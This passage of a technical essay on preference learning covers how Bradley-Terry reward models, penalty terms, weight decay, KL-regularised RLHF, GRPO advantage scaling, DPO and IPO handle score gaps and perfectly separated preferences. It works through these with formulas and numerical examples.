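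The proof assumes that each pair's outputs can be set independently. A network with shared parameters can therefore give a training pair a probability closer to 1 than the formula does, and the proof guarantees nothing for new pairs. The penalty still strongly resists large gaps, because at a fixed $\tau$ its pull on the gap grows in proportion to $1/(1-\mu)$, and so exponentially in the gap.

The measurements agree with the theory about the direction of the effect. Models trained with $\lambda$ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 all gave preferred responses higher win probabilities as training went on, and a smaller $\lambda$ led to higher probabilities and higher confidence late in training. The best-calibrated model used 0.1, the weakest of the three penalties.

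In the earlier test with partly reversed examples, the shrinking penalty gave the lowest error with 32 examples. With four examples, the average error was 0.20 with a fixed penalty, 0.24 with the shrinking penalty, 0.25 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and 0.28 with the Beta version without a penalty. The improvement therefore comes from the penalty, not the Beta distribution itself.

The paper also says the theorem guarantees protection against over-optimisation, in which a language model earns ever higher rewards while its responses get worse. A finite win probability on a training pair does not guarantee that protection, because over-optimisation concerns new responses. The paper reports no test of whether its rewards and a trusted measure of quality diverge during training.

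Its reinforcement learning experiment trained a small language model on mathematics problems. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test started at 37.2 percent and rose as follows:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Beta-prior model, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 53.8% |
| Beta-prior model, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50.2% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 51.4% |
| Checking the final answer | 50.4% |

With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences among the four could be due to chance, and they provide no evidence that the stronger penalty helped.

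The reward in this experiment also has an offset problem. The reward is the utility multiplied by a positive confidence, but the loss depends only on the sum of the confidences and the difference between the utilities. One best fit at a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the winner utility 2.4 and confidence 3, and the loser utility 0 and confidence 8, so their rewards are 7.2 and 0. Adding 2 to both utilities leaves the loss unchanged but makes the rewards 13.2 and 16, so the loser now has the higher reward.

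### One pair under each method

The table compares the methods on one pair with free scores, where A wins every comparison. The last column describes the best fit when parameters are shared. Weight decay penalises the squares of the model's parameters. With free scores, the parameters are the scores, so weight decay has the same effect as the squared penalty.

| Method | Change to the loss | Gap, 1 judgement | Gap, 1,000 judgements | What it fixes | Limited with shared parameters |
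|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | infinite | infinite | neither offset nor scale | nothing |
| Ghost item, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | half a win and half a loss for each response | 1.51 | 7.64 | offset and scale | training scores |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | adds $\alpha d$ for each judgement | 2.20 | 2.20 | scale | training gaps |
| 10% random answers | replaces $\sigma(d)$ by $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$ | infinite | infinite | neither | nothing |
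| Squared penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | adds $\lambda r^2/2$ for each response | 2.13 | 7.84 | offset and scale | training scores |
| Hinge loss, margin 1 | replaces the loss by $\max(0, 1-d)$ | 1 or more | 1 or more | neither | nothing |
| Beta prior, $\lambda = 0.1$ | adds a divergence from the prior for each judgement | 2.40 | 2.40 | scale | training gaps |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.1$ | adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$ once | 2.13 | 7.84 | offset and scale | parameters, and through them new scores |

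The differences in the third column come mostly from the choice of settings. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.18$ or a squared penalty with $\lambda = 0.24$ would also give a gap of 1.51 after one judgement. After a thousand judgements, the gap would still be 1.51 with label smoothing, but 7.07 with the squared penalty and 7.64 with the ghost item.

Reward modellers seldom have a thousand judgements of one pair, and more often have thousands of different pairs that support the same rule. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs with a single error feature, label smoothing still gives a gap of 2.20 and the squared penalty 2.13, because every new pair adds its own penalty. Weight decay adds its penalty only once for each parameter, however many pairs there are.

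### Weight decay

If the data loss is a sum over pairs, weight decay at $\lambda = 0.1$ lets the gap in this error example grow to 9.3. A feature that occurs in only one pair and separates it by one unit would get a weight of 1.6. When the model can use both the error feature and an accidental detail of each pair, weight decay makes the weight on errors 10,000 times the weight on each detail, so it favours the rule that many judgements support. If the data loss is an average instead, the same $\lambda$ is in effect 10,000 times as strong, and the gap is only 1.6.

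In a linear model, weight decay gives every dataset exactly one best $\theta$. It sets the weight to zero for any feature that no training response has, such as the presence of a table in the earlier example, whereas pseudo-comparisons leave that weight undetermined. Weight decay also limits the length of $\theta$, which limits the scores of new responses. With 1,000 pairs and $\lambda = 0.1$, a new response can score at most 118 times the length of its feature vector.

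A finite limit does not guarantee useful scores. In the two-feature example, weight decay at $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the new response's lead over B to 0.05, but A's lead over B falls to 0.0005. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, A leads B by 0.40 and the new response leads B by 40. Both leads come from the same weight, so the new response's lead is a hundred times A's at any penalty.

Weight decay is more helpful when several parameter settings produce the same training scores. In the earlier network with score $b(ax + z)$, the training responses determined only the product $ab = 0.76$. Given that product, $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when both weights are about 0.87. With the ghost item and very slight weight decay, the new response with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$ therefore scores about 0.87. The other setting, $a = 0.001$ and $b = 760$, gives that response a score of 760 and has a far larger penalty. Developers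 can use pseudo-comparisons to limit the training scores and weight decay to choose among the parameters that produce them.

Weight decay restrains the scores less in deeper networks. If a score $r$ is the product of $L$ weights, the smallest penalty that can produce it grows like $|r|^{2/L}$. Doubling the score multiplies this penalty by four with one weight, by two with two weights, and by only about 1.15 with ten. Normalisation layers further weaken the link between the size of the weights and the size of the scores. They rescale their input to a standard size, so shrinking all the weights just before such a layer hardly changes the scores.

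Short training runs limit the effect of weight decay even more. AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* trained its models for 512 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and then fell. Over such a run, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink the weights by about 0.013 percent. If Adam kept pushing a weight in one direction at full speed, the decay would stop it only at a size of about 10, hundreds of times larger than a typical starting weight in a reward head. Such a run ends long before weight decay noticeably affects the gaps.

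## What the scale of the scores does to the trained model

When developers train the language model on the reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

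Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. A prompt's offset changes only $Z(x)$, so it has no effect on the trained model. The scale does have an effect, but only relative to $\beta$: doubling all the scores is the same as halving $\beta$.

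For two responses A and B, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are the reference model's odds times $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the score gap. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, the chance of A is $\sigma(d/\beta)$:

| Gap $d$ | $\beta$ | Chance of A rather than B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | 82% |
| 7.6 | 1 | 99.95% |
| 7.6 | 5 | 82% |
| 1.51 | 0.1 | 99.99997% |

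With the default ghost item, the score gap is 1.51 after one judgement and 7.6 after a thousand unanimous judgements. Both gaps are finite, but at $\beta = 0.1$ even the smaller one makes the trained model nearly deterministic, with only a 1 in 3.6 million chance of producing B.

The effect of a score gap also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model writes A once for every 999 times it writes B, a gap of 1.51 at $\beta = 1$ raises A's chance only to 0.45 percent, while a gap of 7.6 raises it to two in three. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) approximates the total divergence between the reference model and the best model as $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$ when $\beta$ is large compared with the scores. In that range, doubling the scores makes the divergence about four times as large.

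Developers can tune $\beta$, so a factor common to all the scores does little harm if they notice it. But no choice of $\beta$ can correct the ratio between two gaps. For example, if A wins two times out of three in one pair and another pair is judged only once, long training with free scores gives gaps of 0.69 and 7.6. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model then chooses the winner 67 and 99.95 percent of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 5 lowers the second figure to 82 percent, but it also lowers the first to 53 percent. With the default ghost item, the gaps are 0.59 and 1.51, and $\beta = 1$ gives 64 and 82 percent.

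The formula describes the best possible model, which a real training run may never reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures with the same optimum. One replaces the reference model with the current model at the start of each round, and the other keeps the original reference but lowers the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. Replacing the reference worked better. The paper attributes this to the penalty keeping the model close to the region where the reward model has so far been accurate.

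### Methods that ignore the scale

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the scores. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score, so a gap of 0.01 leads to the same choice as a gap of 1,000. If A and B are equally likely, the method returns A unless all $n$ samples are B, so A's chance is 75 percent with two samples and 99.9 percent with ten. The number of samples, rather than $\beta$, controls how strongly the method favors A. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out that a fitted reward can identify the best response correctly and still give the wrong probabilities at a finite $\beta$.

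Reinforcement learning can also use ranks. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, argue that the unbounded scores of reward models make training unstable. For tasks without a checkable answer, they replace the scores of a group of responses with evenly spaced values from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. On a writing benchmark, doing this to the scores of two existing reward models improved results in most domains. The drawback is that responses in neighbouring ranks end up the same distance apart whether they are nearly equal or very different.

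Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, keeps more of the information in the scores. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of that response. *ViRA* (2026) proves that adding the same number to all of a group's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher. They are 1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 1.51 or 7.6.

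Dividing by the standard deviation does not protect against a single extreme score. Suppose eight responses score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7. The response that scores 6 has an advantage of 1.09, and the one that scores 0 has −1.53. If the top score is 150 instead of 7, those advantages become −0.32 and −0.44, so training lowers the probability of the second-best response almost as fast as that of the worst. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one score in a group of $G$ responses grows, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ and the differences among the other advantages vanish. Before computing the standard deviation, they limit how far any one score can lie from the centre of the group. A reward model with moderate training scores can still produce such an outlier, because pseudo-comparisons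 do not limit its scores on new responses.

The division also changes the relative weight of prompts. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups an improvement at success rate $p$ counts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An improvement at a success rate of 1 percent counts five times as much as the same improvement at 50 percent. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. Without the division, the scale of the scores matters again.

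Papers from 2026 differ in how they scale advantages. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model trained with the standard division, though its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and could not grow without bound anyway. The main experiments in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) leave the advantages unscaled. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also uses unscaled advantages by default and tests the standard division only for comparison. *ViRA* divides all advantages in a batch by one number, which cancels a common factor but preserves the ratios between gaps.

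### Scores made of probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best model and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from every gap. What remains can serve as a score,

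$$s(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and DPO trains the language model directly with the Bradley-Terry loss on these scores. If training makes a response more likely than it was under the reference model, its score is positive.

For a ranking of several responses, the scores $s$ replace $r$ in the Plackett-Luce formula, so the worth of a response is $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a response with a worth of 6 is six times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, for A to have twice the worth of B, the ratio of A's probability to B's must be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times what it is under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

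*Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies this listwise loss to full rankings of video captions. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first factor, which compares the best response with all the others and ignores the order of the rest. Both losses have the Plackett-Luce model's problem with perfect separation, but the scores that diverge are now computed from the language model's own probabilities.

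### Why the penalty can fail

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if everyone prefers A to B, the best model never writes B, however large the penalty weight $\beta$ is. The Bradley-Terry gap is infinite in this case, and dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite. The same happens when a few annotators agree by chance, even if other people would prefer B.

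In theory, the same argument applies to RLHF with a reward model, since its best-fitting rewards are infinite too. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because the reward model underfits. Its training ends before the gaps between rewards become very large, and because the gaps are finite, the penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

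Early stopping can also limit DPO, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge. But training the language model longer in DPO widens the score gaps between responses. A finished reward model has fixed gaps, so even endless reinforcement learning multiplies the original odds of one response over another by at most $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the gap between them. Pseudo-comparisons would limit a reward model's gaps deliberately, whereas with underfitting the limit depends on the learning rate and the stopping time.

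Azar and colleagues illustrated the failure with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, all consistent with one ranking. They gave the model one free parameter per response and trained it for 18,000 steps. With DPO, it ended up always choosing the top response, at every $\beta$ they tried. This toy problem confirms the algebra but cannot show how often language models fail this way, because their scores are not free parameters.

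### Aiming at a finite gap

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. The resulting loss for a pair is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

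where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The loss rises on both sides of the target, so a larger gap is as bad as a smaller one.

In units of the score $s$, the target gap is $\beta h = 0.5$ at every $\beta$, a third of the default ghost item's gap for one judgement. If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the trained model chooses the winner with probability $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 99.3 percent at $\beta = 0.1$, 62 percent at $\beta = 1$ and 51 percent at $\beta = 10$. Here too, a small $\beta$ makes the model nearly deterministic.

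When a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, the best score gap under IPO is $(2p-1)/2$, which is 0.17 for two wins out of three. The gap therefore depends on the strength of the preference but not on the amount of evidence, since one judgement and a thousand unanimous ones both give 0.5.

This means that more evidence for the same ranking can shrink the gap between its best and worst responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a chain of comparisons in which each response beats only the next. With three responses, IPO puts the first and last two target gaps apart. Adding the comparison between first and last, which agrees with the chain, reduces this to 1.33 target gaps, because the loss now also pushes that pair's gap towards the target. For a ranking of nine responses, using all 36 pairs instead of the eight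 neighbouring ones shrinks the range from 8 target gaps to 1.78.

IPO also controls only the responses in the data. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, two of which are in the data. Infinitely many models minimise the loss, because nothing determines the probability of the third response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real datasets almost always have too few constraints, and that the penalty therefore fails under IPO as well.

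### How probability moves to unseen responses

Fisch and colleagues studied DPO on data that resemble real preference datasets more closely. In their main proposition, they assume that no response appears in more than one pair, each pair has one judgement, and the model has a separate parameter for every response. Under these assumptions, for any positive $\beta$, the loss approaches its minimum only as the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's goes to infinity in every pair.

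They add that $\beta$ can slow this process but cannot change where it leads. The growth formula for a single pair shows how. With one free parameter per response and small steps of gradient descent, the score gap $d = \beta h$ satisfies $d + e^d = 1 + 2\beta^2 t$. Dividing $d$ by $\beta$ gives the change $h$ in the log-odds of A against B:

| $\beta$ | $h$ at $t = 100$ | $h$ at $t = 1{,}000$ | $h$ at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
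|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 29 | 99 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, A's chance against B is 73 percent at $t = 100$ and 87 percent at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. A large $\beta$ can therefore effectively limit the shift toward A in a run of realistic length, even though the values in every row of the table grow without bound.

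A corollary in the same paper concerns where the probability goes. The loss depends on the ratio between winner and loser, not on how likely the winner is. Suppose the reference model writes A and B 10 percent of the time each and other responses 80 percent of the time. Two trained models could have these probabilities:

| | A (winner) | B (loser) | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
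| First trained model | 20% | 0.0002% | 80% |
| Second trained model | 0.1% | 0.000001% | 99.9% |

In both trained models A is 100,000 times as likely as B, so DPO gives them the same loss at any $\beta$. Yet the second model produces the preferred response a hundred times less often than before. Fisch and colleagues prove that the loss can approach its minimum while nearly all the probability moves to responses that no annotator has seen. The loss approaches its minimum whenever every loser's probability goes to zero and every winner's stays positive.

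To see which responses gain probability, they analysed a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. In this model, DPO shifts probability towards texts that repeat the one word that most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because stopping at the right time for similar pairs leaves very different pairs undertrained.

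Their remedy, which they call distillation, brings back an explicit reward model. Developers train one on the preferences, then train the language model with a squared loss to match the gap between its own scores to the reward gap. The reward model's scores are finite, so the targets are finite too. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the best distilled model is the same as the best model from reinforcement learning. A more cautious version uses several reward models and penalizes the language model for giving too little probability to responses that the reference model would write.

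In their main experiment, on summaries of online posts, Fisch and colleagues used a reward model in place of annotators. They drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When the longer summary won at most half the time, which made the task harder, all the distilled models beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60 percent of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

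On ordinary helpfulness data, distillation gained little over DPO. Against the model before preference training, DPO won 64.2 percent of comparisons, distillation from one reward model won 65.6 percent, and distillation from several won 65.8 percent. When single-model distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2 percent. Another variant added the caution penalty to DPO without distillation. In the paper's analysis this variant also has a finite optimum, but it did no better than the distilled models in the summary experiment, so finite targets alone do not explain the gains. The several reward models had different length biases, and the language model could learn from those that did not share the bias of its training data.

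Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm the basic diagnosis in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimizing the DPO loss sets every gap to the true log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when everyone agrees. They also note that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio improves. Their guarantees for finite datasets apply to models with clipped scores, so these too depend on a limit that the DPO loss does not impose.

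*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to IPO, whose finite target prevents infinite gaps but can still be wrong. Training with DPO or IPO starts from the reference model, where $h = 0$. With almost any set of judgements, the loss can then fall further as $h$ moves away from zero, even on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Hu, Kong and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO must make the model worse on these prompts if it improves the model on the others.

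### Pseudo-comparisons in DPO

Developers could add a ghost item to DPO in the same way as to a reward model. In DPO, a score of 0 means that the trained model and the reference model are equally likely to write the response. Half a win and half a loss against the ghost item therefore pull the probability of each training response back towards its probability under the reference model.

At $\beta = 1$, one judgement with the default weight makes A 2.13 times as likely as before and B 0.47 times as likely. In the example where A and B each start at 10 percent, A rises to 21 percent and B falls to 5 percent. The pseudo-comparisons also distinguish the two trained models that DPO does not. They add 6.2 to the loss of the first and 10.4 to the loss of the second. The second addition is larger because that model also moved A far below its original probability.

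The earlier limit on the average training score holds here from the first step, since DPO normally starts from the reference model, where all scores are zero. For pairs and the default weight, the average size of the scores is at most 2.08 as long as the total loss stays below its starting value. But a score is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the limit on the average log-ratio is 20.8, which allows a response to become a billion times more or less likely than under the reference model. Developers would have to raise $\varepsilon$ or $\beta$ to keep the probabilities moderate.

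In the example, the anchors leave 74 percent of the probability for unseen responses but do not determine how the model divides it. The model could give all of it to a single meaningless text without penalty. The problem is larger with real prompts. Any particular long response is extremely unlikely, so the training responses together hold a negligible share of the probability, and the rest lies on texts without an anchor.

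The penalty in reinforcement learning does reach those texts, because developers compute it on the current model's own responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a result by Song and colleagues that reflects this difference. DPO and IPO are sure to find the best model only if the data cover everything any model might write, whereas reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best model writes. The survey also describes a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the annotated pairs and adds the KL penalty on fresh samples. In such a hybrid, pseudo-comparisons would limit the ratios on annotated responses, and the KL penalty would restrain the ratios on other responses.
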